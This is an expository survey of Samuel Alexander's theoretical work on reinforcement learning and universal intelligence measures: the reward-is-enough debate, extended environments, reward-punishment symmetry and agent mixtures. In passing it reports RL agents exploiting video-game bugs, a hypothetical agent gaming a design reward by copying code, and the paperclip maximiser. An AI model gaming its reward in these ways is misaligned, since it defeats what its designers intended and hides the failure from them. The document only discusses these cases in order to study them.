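Alexander argues that an AGI should be capable of whatever humans can do, including in large, well-funded teams. This is his reply to the objection that designing agents may seem too large a task to demand of one agent, since it can take a research team and a great deal of computing. If the task takes n collaborating humans, it may take n collaborating AGIs. He had already argued for such collaboration in his paper on the Knight–Darwin law.

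A more serious objection comes from evolution. Silver and his co-authors suggest that reproductive success can be seen as a reward signal that drove the emergence of natural intelligence. On that view, RL has already produced human beings, who design RL agents. Alexander answers that natural selection weeds out unsuitable mutations without rewarding or punishing anyone. There is also no obvious way to turn fitness into a reward. A mutation might increase both fertility and sensitivity to heat, so that its carriers multiply for many generations and then all die in one heat wave. It is equally unclear whether 20 weak children should count for more than 3 strong ones.

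One could also cheat by rewarding the parent for typing out an existing agent's exact code. Alexander rejects this because copying takes none of the ingenuity that design requires, just as memorising one fixed strategy is not learning chess. He grants that the example shows how hard it would be to define "rewarding design" precisely. Rewarding an agent for typing its *own* code would be more interesting, but he tentatively doubts that any environment could do this, because of his earlier result that a machine can know its own truthfulness or its own code, but not both.

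Finally, Alexander accepts that RL might help human researchers build an AGI, for instance by designing better processors, but he does not think RL would then have led to AGI "directly". If such indirect help counted, he argues, one could also claim that the inventor of the sail discovered America, or that a word processor is enough for AGI.

### Abilities that nobody rewards

The weakest step in Alexander's argument is the claim that some environment must reward the design of agents directly. Silver and his co-authors had explicitly set such cases aside. They note that a designer can induce almost any behaviour by choosing a reward for it, but they call their own hypothesis much stronger because it holds that abilities arise *implicitly* while an agent pursues something else. In their best-known example, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects, and may invent new technologies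 for collecting pebbles. One such technology would be a pebble-collecting robot trained by RL, which the agent would have designed without any reward for designing agents.

In a footnote, Alexander considers whether an environment might reward some other behaviour that requires designing agents along the way. He asks how we could know that it was required, since a clever agent might find a way around it, as RL agents have learned to exploit bugs in video games. He concludes that to be confident, we need an environment that rewards the design of agents as its primary objective.

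This is a reasonable point about predicting what an agent will learn, but a weaker one about what reward can achieve, because we can check after training whether the agent designs good agents. Direct rewards do not give certainty either, since a clever parent might find flaws in f. Evolution also supports Silver's side, even if Alexander is right that it is not RL, because natural selection produced people who can design RL agents without ever favouring anyone for doing so. Alexander's demand for evidence is still justified, because the pebble collector is only a thought experiment.

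### The objection to a single reward

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021), another reply to the same article, argues that an intelligent agent needs several rewards at once, one for each of its objectives. It accepts that a scalar reward, a single number, is enough for learning knowledge and for imitation. But animals pursue food, water, safety and company, and the importance of each changes with circumstances. If its goals change, an agent that sees only a combined total also has little information to use, while one that sees each reward separately can learn about each in advance.

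Silver and his co-authors had anticipated this objection, replying that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and his co-authors answer that some good compromises don't come out best under any weighting. For example, suppose an agent can score 10 on safety and 0 on speed, 0 on safety and 10 on speed, or 4 on both. Any weights that add up to 1 give at least one of the extremes a total of 5 or more, while the compromise always gets 4. A designer who cares most about the worse of the two scores would choose the compromise. But that designer could still use a single number, by rewarding the agent at the end with the smaller of its two scores, so the example counts against weighted sums but not against every scalar reward.

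Their other example, a lexicographic ordering, is harder to answer. It gives one objective absolute priority over the next, as with avoiding death in Alexander's medical example, and in general no single real number can represent this. This part of their reply is therefore close to Alexander's argument against real-valued rewards. In his own reply to Silver, he does not raise this objection and asks only for evidence about one ability.

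Vamplew and colleagues also make an argument about safety, which Alexander does not. They compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, an imagined superintelligence that consumes all available resources to make paperclips. They want an agent to keep its objectives separate, so that people can see which trade-off it made and adjust it. This could make mistakes easier to diagnose, though they admit it would not guarantee control of a superhuman system.

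### Evidence since 2021

Automated methods have since discovered RL algorithms that compete with the best human designs. In *disco rl*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), including Silver and Singh, summarise their work published in *Nature*. They used a neural network in place of the hand-written rule by which an agent learns. At first, the network gave random instructions. A large population of agents used it to learn, each in its own environment, while the system measured their performance and adjusted the network to improve it. The researchers discovered one rule on 57 Atari games and then tested it on two sets of environments that they had not used to develop it. The discovered rules matched or beat the best existing ones on several challenging benchmarks.

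This experiment differs from the test that Alexander described. The agents in the population earned rewards for playing games, and none of them wrote another agent's code. Human researchers built the outer process that improved the rule. That process was a specialised optimiser, while Alexander's parent is a general-purpose agent that could have learned chess instead. The result still bears on his worry about f, because average performance on a few dozen games, though a crude measure of an agent, was good enough to produce a learning rule that also works elsewhere.

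Language models have become good at AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight open-ended research tasks, such as choosing training data or modelling human preferences. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 processor. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

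Unlike Alexander's test, TasteVal examines models after their training, so it does not show what a reward for designing agents would teach them. The model under test also writes no experiment code, and its score depends on how well a solution does at one task, not on the general ability of a child agent. The tasks also called for less originality than inventing a new kind of agent. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the model-submitted solutions, and it found none with a component new to the literature. The human experts submitted none either.

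The results are more relevant to the question of unrewarded abilities. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that skill at designing experiments may have improved through general progress, without being a direct aim of training. If so, this is the kind of implicit ability that Silver and his co-authors predicted. It does not clearly support their conjecture, because RL is only part of these models' training, and the text they first learn from includes research papers on RL. Today's models can write working RL agents on request, so the position that Alexander offered to sceptics has become hard to defend. Whether reward alone could have taught them to do this remains an open question.

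### Environments that simulate the agent

When Alexander doubted that an agent could learn to type its own code, he imagined an environment that contains the agent's code and orders the agent to disobey it. He had a general theory of such environments. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021), written for the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, defines an extended environment as one that can simulate the agent and respond to what it would have done in other circumstances. Of Alexander's coauthors, the title page lists only Oscar Martinez with him at the SEC. It lists Michael Castaneda at the software company KX and Kevin Compher at the investment firm In-Q-Tel, so if they were also SEC colleagues, it was at another time.

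An extended environment is a function of both the history and the agent, so it can run a copy of the agent on any other history and base the next reward on the result. Rewinding an ordinary environment would not have the same effect, because the agent would remember its first attempt.

The easiest example to follow is "Tempting Button". On each turn there is a 25% chance that the agent sees a button. If it does, it gets 1 for pushing the button and −1 for not pushing. If there is no button, the agent's action makes no difference. The environment simulates what the agent would have done if there had been one, and gives −1 if it would have pushed and 1 if it would not. An agent that always pushes averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per turn, while one that never pushes averages +0.5. The best policy is therefore never to push, even though pushing is rewarded whenever the button appears. This resembles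 Newcomb's paradox, in which a player does better by being the sort of person who declines a small, certain prize. Extended environments can also express a version of that paradox.

Alexander and his co-authors ran four standard learning algorithms in this environment for 100,000 steps, repeating each test with five random seeds:

| Algorithm | Average reward per turn |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.449 |
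| DQN | −0.467 |
| A2C | −0.498 |
| PPO | −0.242 |

All four did worse than an agent that tossed a coin, which would average 0, and A2C came very close to the worst possible score. The algorithms learn that pushing is rewarded whenever there is a button, and nothing they do in the other rooms seems to affect what happens there.

To turn such examples into a measure, Alexander and colleagues take the Legg–Hutter formula and sum over extended environments as well as ordinary ones. The new measure can distinguish agents that the original cannot. For example, two agents might both take action *a* in every situation they can reach, and differ only in what they would do after taking action *b*, which neither ever does. They earn the same reward in every ordinary environment, but an extended environment can simulate that impossible situation and reward only one of them.

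The authors argue that an agent needs self-reflection to do well on average across all these environments. Their examples do not fully support this. An agent could follow one rule for a thousand turns of Tempting Button and another for the next thousand, then keep whichever earned more. It would learn to leave the button alone without working out what it would do in other circumstances. An agent that never pushes buttons also gets the best score. The authors accept that very simple agents can succeed in very simple environments by luck, and consider their examples too simple to be practical benchmarks.

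### The "reality check" experiment

They also propose a change to standard agents that they call a "reality check". The modified agent checks whether it would really have taken every action in its history. If so, it acts as the original agent would. If not, it repeats its first action forever. In real interactions the check always succeeds, so the modified agent behaves exactly like the original in every ordinary environment. The check fails only when the agent is simulated with a history that could not really have occurred.

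The environment "Ignore Rewards" shows why this could help. It gives the agent a reward of 1 if the agent would have taken the same action had all its past rewards been 0, and −1 otherwise. A learner's actions depend on its rewards, so the altered history soon contains an action that the simulated copy would not have taken. From then on, the copy repeats its first action, so the environment rewards the real agent for that action and punishes all others, which is easy to learn.

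For the experiment, the authors combined this environment with CartPole, a standard exercise in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They compare the combination to a game with several joysticks of different colours that all control the cart in the same way. The agent has to balance the pole, but it is also penalised for using a different joystick from the one it would have used if all its rewards had been 0. A second combination penalises the agent for using a different joystick from the one it would have used if it learned at half the speed.

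They tested DQN and PPO, each with and without the reality check, for 10,000 CartPole episodes in both combinations, and repeated everything ten times with different random seeds. They first modified the algorithms so that two copies with the same training always act alike, since otherwise a simulation would not show what the real agent would do. The reality check significantly improved both algorithms in both environments. The paper graphs the average rewards but does not give numbers for the size of the improvement.

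The experiment supports the authors' conjecture that the change helps in environments of this kind, but it is weaker evidence that the modified agents are more self-reflective. Asking "would I really have done that?" is a form of self-reflection, as the authors say, but the programmers built it in rather than having the agents learn it. It also helps by making the simulated copy so predictable that the real agent has little left to work out. An agent that always used the red joystick would avoid every penalty in both combinations without any self-reflection. The authors say that whether the reality check raises an agent's score on their full measure depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, as Legg–Hutter scores do.

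## The work with Marcus Hutter on scoring agents

Alexander had been proposing alternatives to the Legg–Hutter measure since 2019. In 2021 he published a revision of the measure itself with Marcus Hutter, one of its two inventors, who was then at DeepMind and the Australian National University. Hutter had also defined AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every computable environment, treats simpler ones as more probable and always chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No program can compute AIXI, but theorists use it as a standard of perfect behaviour. Hutter and Alexander wrote two papers together, both relevant to how the measure depends on the choice of universal Turing machine.

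### How much depends on the machine

For predicting a sequence of digits, the choice of machine hardly matters, because a different machine adds at most a fixed number of wrong predictions. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that there is no similar guarantee for the scores of agents. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 0 forever if an agent's first action is the one chosen by an AIXI built with one machine, and a reward of 1 forever after any other first action. Some other universal machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. If we measure with that machine, and scale total rewards to lie between 0 and 1, this AIXI scores at most 0.001, while every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

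Conversely, for any agent that a program can compute, even one that does nothing, some machine brings its score as close as we like to the maximum. Leike and Hutter concluded that the score is "entirely subjective".

Their machines are contrived, so it would help to have a rule that excludes them. Markus Müller had tried in 2010 to weight machines by how briefly other machines can simulate them, but the weights he was looking for do not exist. One could also demand short translations to and from some reference machine, but then someone has to choose the reference machine. Leike and Hutter left the matter as a question: "But what are other desirable properties of a UTM?" (UTM stands for universal Turing machine.)

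### Dual agents and dual environments

In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) proposed one answer, that the machine should treat rewards and punishments alike. The original measure has no punishments because its rewards lie between 0 and 1, so they first extended the range to between −1 and 1. An environment now counts as suitable if a program can compute it and every agent's expected total reward exists and lies between −1 and 1. The total may not exist if, for example, rewards alternate between 1 and −1, because the running total never settles.

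Punishments make it possible to define a mirror image of every agent and every environment. Write h′ for the history h with the sign of every reward reversed. The dual agent π′ and the dual environment μ′ are then

π′(a | h) = π(a | h′)

μ′(o, r | h) = μ(o, −r | h′)

The first line gives the probability of action a after history h, and the second gives the probability of observation o and reward r. The dual agent does what the original would do if it mistook every reward for a punishment and vice versa. The dual environment gives the opposite of the reward the original would give. When a dual agent meets a dual environment, only the signs of the rewards change from the original encounter, so V(π′, μ′) = −V(π, μ). Since the dual of a dual is the original, V(π, μ′) = −V(π′, μ) as well.

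For example, suppose an environment pays 0.5 if the agent's first action is L and −0.5 if it is R, and nothing afterwards. An agent that always plays L gains 0.5 there and loses 0.5 in the dual, so the two cancel if they have equal weight. To see what happens with an agent that learns, let the environment pay for the second action in the same way:

| Agent | Total in the environment | Total in its dual | Sum |
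|---|---|---|---|
| Always plays L | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Plays L, then switches if punished | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dual of the learner: plays L, then switches if rewarded | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The cancellation requires μ and μ′ to have the same weight, so their shortest programs must be equally long. Alexander and Hutter show how to turn any universal machine into one with this property. Every program on the new machine starts with an extra digit, POS or NEG. After POS, the new machine runs the rest of the program as the old one would. After NEG, it reverses the signs of the rewards in the history, runs the rest of the program on the result, and then reverses the sign of the reward that comes out. Changing the first digit of any program for μ therefore gives a program for μ′ of the same length. The machine must be able to detect where the program ends and the history begins, which restricts how one may encode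 histories. Alexander and Hutter took the idea of a sign digit from Shane Legg and Joel Veness, who had used it in their approximation of the measure.

The main theorem then takes four lines:

Υ(π′) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π′, μ)

= −Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ′)

= −Σ 2^(−K(μ′)) V(π, μ′)

= −Υ(π)

The second line uses the rule about duals, and the third uses the equal program lengths. The last line holds because taking the dual of every suitable environment gives the same environments in a different order. This is why Alexander and Hutter reverse the sign of each reward instead of subtracting 1 from it. Subtracting 1 would also turn rewards into punishments, but it would turn an environment that always gives a reward of 0 into one that gives −1 forever, and the total would not converge.

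An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual, so its score equals its own negative and must be 0. Alexander and Hutter regard this as a good reason to choose a symmetric machine, since such an agent succeeds only by luck. But a superb chess program that ignores rewards also scores 0, because it loses as much in the environment that punishes winning as it gains in ordinary chess. Elsewhere in the paper, they suggest that one could measure chess intelligence by choosing a machine on which chess environments have short programs. On a symmetric machine, that would measure how well an agent works out from its rewards whether it should win or lose, rather than how well it plays.

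### What symmetry leaves undecided

The simplest version of Leike and Hutter's trick fails under symmetry. If a first action leads to permanent reward in one environment and permanent punishment in its dual, and the agent has seen nothing to distinguish the two, its gains and losses cancel.

A small change to the environment brings the problem back. Suppose it first gives a reward of 0.01, then 0.99 for L or −0.99 for R. In the dual, the first reward is −0.01, then L earns −0.99 and R earns 0.99. An agent that plays L after a reward and R after a punishment totals 1 in the first environment and 0.98 in the dual, while an agent that does the opposite totals −0.98 and −1. A symmetric machine can give nearly all the weight to this pair of environments, which puts the first agent near the top of the scale and the second near the bottom, whatever they do elsewhere.

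Alexander and Hutter include an exercise that extends their method to relabelling actions, which would rule out the preference for L. The designer of the machine could then reward repeating the first action instead, which relabelling does not affect. In general, the POS and NEG construction accepts any machine, and any environment that machine favoured is still favoured, along with its dual. Symmetry is therefore a reasonable requirement, but it excludes only one kind of bias. Alexander and Hutter do not claim to have removed the subjectivity, and they suggest that it may be useful because there may be many kinds of intelligence to measure.

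### Negative intelligence

On a symmetric machine, every agent with a positive score has a dual with a negative one. Alexander and Hutter expected this to be the main objection to their paper. They argue that if intelligence means collecting rewards across many environments, then an agent that collects punishments should score below zero.

They also give a case for the opposite view, that an agent that reliably finds punishments may be intelligent but have unusual aims. Someone who answers every question wrong on a true-or-false test must know the answers, and Socrates says in Plato's *Lesser Hippias* that an ignorant person who wanted to lie would often tell the truth by accident. The view fits the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. On this view, the absolute value |Υ| would be the better measure. Alexander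 and Hutter call the two measures equally valid, Υ as a measure of performance and |Υ| as a measure of how consistently an agent pushes its total reward towards one extreme.

The word "consistently" matters because an agent that seeks large rewards in half its environments and large punishments in the other half can score 0 on both measures. Its gains and losses may cancel in the sum before the absolute value is taken.

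If we knew that an agent's score was negative, we could make good use of the agent by reversing the sign of its rewards. This raises the question of whether a program can work out the sign. On some asymmetric machines it is easy. If an environment that gives everyone a total of 1 has most of the weight, every score is positive. On at least one symmetric machine it is impossible, and the proof uses the halting problem. Almost all the weight goes to the following environment and its dual:

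1. The environment gives a reward of 0.01 and waits for the agent to type in a program.
2. If the agent does so, the environment gives −0.51 and starts running the program.
3. It gives 0 on every turn while the program runs, and 1 if the program ever stops.

One agent types in a certain program if its first reward is positive, and otherwise types nothing. It earns 0.5 in the environment if the program stops and −0.5 if it doesn't, and it earns −0.01 in the dual either way. Its score is positive exactly when the program stops, so anyone who could compute the sign of every agent's score could solve the halting problem. Alexander and Hutter left open whether the sign is computable on any symmetric machine.

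### Mixing agents

The 2021 paper also gives an informal argument for symmetry that does not depend on the details of the measure. The argument uses an agent that tosses a coin at the start and from then on acts as π if the coin lands heads, or as π′ if it lands tails. Swapping heads and tails turns this agent into its dual but makes no real difference, so the two should have the same score. If an agent and its dual can have the same score only when that score is 0, the coin-tossing agent must score 0. Its score should also be the average of the scores of π and π′, so one score must be the negative of the other.

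But agents in this theory are mathematical functions, with no memory to store the result of a coin toss. Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, found a function that performs exactly as the coin-tossing agent would. David Quarel of the Australian National University and Hutter were co-authors, and Len Du worked at the company WooliesX. They presented the paper at AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics.

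Suppose there are n agents, and the mixture should act as agent i with probability wᵢ. Let Pᵢ(h) be the probability that agent i would take all the actions in history h, given the observations and rewards in h. The mixture then takes action a after h with probability

[w₁P₁(ha) + … + wₙPₙ(ha)] / [w₁P₁(h) + … + wₙPₙ(h)]

where ha is the history h followed by a. If the denominator is 0, the mixture could never have reached h, and the formula makes all actions equally likely.

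The formula applies Bayes' rule to the question of which agent is acting. The mixture starts with the weights as its probabilities for each agent, updates them after each of its own actions, and chooses its next action with the probability they imply. For example, suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 if the first two actions match and 0 otherwise. An equal mixture of "always L" and "always R" plays L or R first with equal probability. If it plays L, that rules out "always R", so it is certain to play L again. The mixture therefore always gets 1, while an agent that tosses a coin on every turn averages 0.5.

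The updating is less drastic if the agents are less predictable. Suppose one agent plays L 90% of the time and the other plays it 10% of the time. After a first L, there is a 90% chance that the first agent is acting, so the mixture plays L again with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Each agent alone also has an 82% chance of repeating its first action.

When we multiply the formula's fractions along a whole history, each denominator cancels the numerator before it, leaving the weighted average of the original agents' probabilities of taking those actions. The mixture's expected total reward in any environment is therefore the weighted average of the original agents' expected totals, and the same holds for its score on any measure that adds up weighted expected totals. The authors point out that mixing cannot make the agents' weaknesses compound one another. It also cannot combine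 their strengths, so a mixture never scores higher than its best member. The authors compare mixtures to ancient Athens, where citizens drew lots for public office. This comparison fits better than the research on groups of cooperating agents that they use to introduce the paper, because the members of a mixture do not cooperate.

### Three results from the mixture formula

Alexander and colleagues use mixtures to turn the informal argument of 2021 into a theorem. A measure is weakly symmetric if every agent that is its own dual scores 0, and strongly symmetric if Υ(π′) = −Υ(π) for every agent π. They prove that the two are equivalent. The harder direction is that weak symmetry implies strong symmetry. It holds because an equal mixture of π and π′ is its own dual, so the average of their scores, which is the mixture's score, must be 0. The theorem gives a further reason to want a symmetric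 machine, since weak symmetry looks like a modest requirement. It is still stronger than requiring agents that ignore rewards to score 0, because an agent can be its own dual and react to the size of a reward but not to its sign. The theorem also does not determine how a particular agent scores.

The second result is that a strict local maximum, an agent that scores higher than every other agent close enough to it, never acts at random in any situation it can reach. Two agents are close if, after every history, they choose each action with almost the same probability. Suppose an agent plays L with probability 60% at some point. It performs exactly like an equal mixture of two agents that play L there with probabilities of 59% and 61% and otherwise act as it does. Its score is therefore the average of theirs, so they cannot both score lower. The same argument applies to strict local minima.

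The paper concludes that designers gain nothing by giving agents true random number generators, such as expensive ones based on quantum mechanics. This is right for agents that can use their whole history, but many practical agents can't. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 if the agent's first two actions differ, and shows the agent the same thing on both turns. An agent that remembers its first action can get 1 without any randomness. An agent with no memory gets 0 if it always does the same thing, and 0.5 on average if it tosses a coin. Randomness can also help against an opponent that predicts the agent by running a copy of it, as in Alexander's extended environments, which the theorem does not cover. The theorem also does not show how to find a local maximum, or whether a given measure has one.

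For the third result, the authors apply the same formula to environments. If a coin toss decides whether an agent will play chess or Go, the agent's expected reward is the average of its expected rewards in the two games, and the coin toss and the games together form a single environment. By mixing infinitely many environments in this way, they prove that for many measures there is one environment in which every agent's expected total reward equals its score. Leike and Hutter had already written the Legg–Hutter score in this form for rewards that shrink with time. The new theorem doesn't require that discounting, and it allows other weights.

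The theorem requires the weights to add up to 1 and expected running totals to stay between −1 and 1 at every step and in the end. Otherwise, some environments could give ever larger total rewards for ever longer before taking them back, and the running total of the mixture might never approach the average of the final totals. When no rewards are negative, the second condition holds automatically, so the theorem covers the original Legg–Hutter measure up to a constant factor. The 2021 version, which allows punishments, includes environments that break this condition, so the proof does not cover it.

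The single environment is not a practical test of intelligence, since for the Legg–Hutter measure its probabilities depend on Kolmogorov complexities that no program can compute. It also contains all the other environments, so the theorem is no evidence that success at one ordinary task indicates general ability.

The paper also shows which groups of agents an environment can single out for higher rewards. If some environment gives every member of a group a higher reward than every non-member, then any mixture of members must be a member, and any mixture of non-members must be a non-member. For example, no environment can reward every agent that never acts at random more than every agent that sometimes does, because "always L" and "always R" both belong to the first group and their mixture belongs to the second.

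### Later use

Few later works clearly use these results, and they are mostly Alexander's own. The mirror images in his 2024 "Garden of Eden" example with Arthur Paul Pedersen are dual environments. In a later revision of *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which lists Alexander as an independent researcher, he and Pedersen reuse the mixture formula. They ask whether the exact definition of reinforcement learning matters, and compare four versions that differ in whether agents, environments, or both may act at random. Two versions are equivalent only if translations in both directions preserve which of two agents does better, and no two of the four are equivalent. In versions with randomness, mixtures can give an endless rising series of expected rewards that all stay below some other reward. Without randomness, every total is a whole number and no such series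 exists. The proof therefore depends on whole-number rewards, and Alexander and Pedersen do not know whether the result holds for fractional rewards.

Quarel and Hutter later wrote a textbook with Elliot Catt, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites. The measure is still in use. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents it as a formal definition of machine intelligence, with AIXI as the upper bound, and treats it as a continuous score that more computing power and data could in principle raise. That description assumes that scores are real numbers. Alexander disputes this assumption elsewhere, but not in his 2021 paper with Hutter.

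*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) criticises a different part of the measure. It supports judging an agent by its decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that justifies giving simpler environments more weight. Using a symmetric machine does not answer this objection, because simpler environments still get more weight.

Hutter has recently worked on a problem close to Alexander's interest in self-reflection. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), which he co-authored, extends AIXI to agents that regard themselves as part of the world and predict their own actions as well as what they will observe. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it can expect the copy to cooperate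 if it does, which gives it a reason to cooperate.
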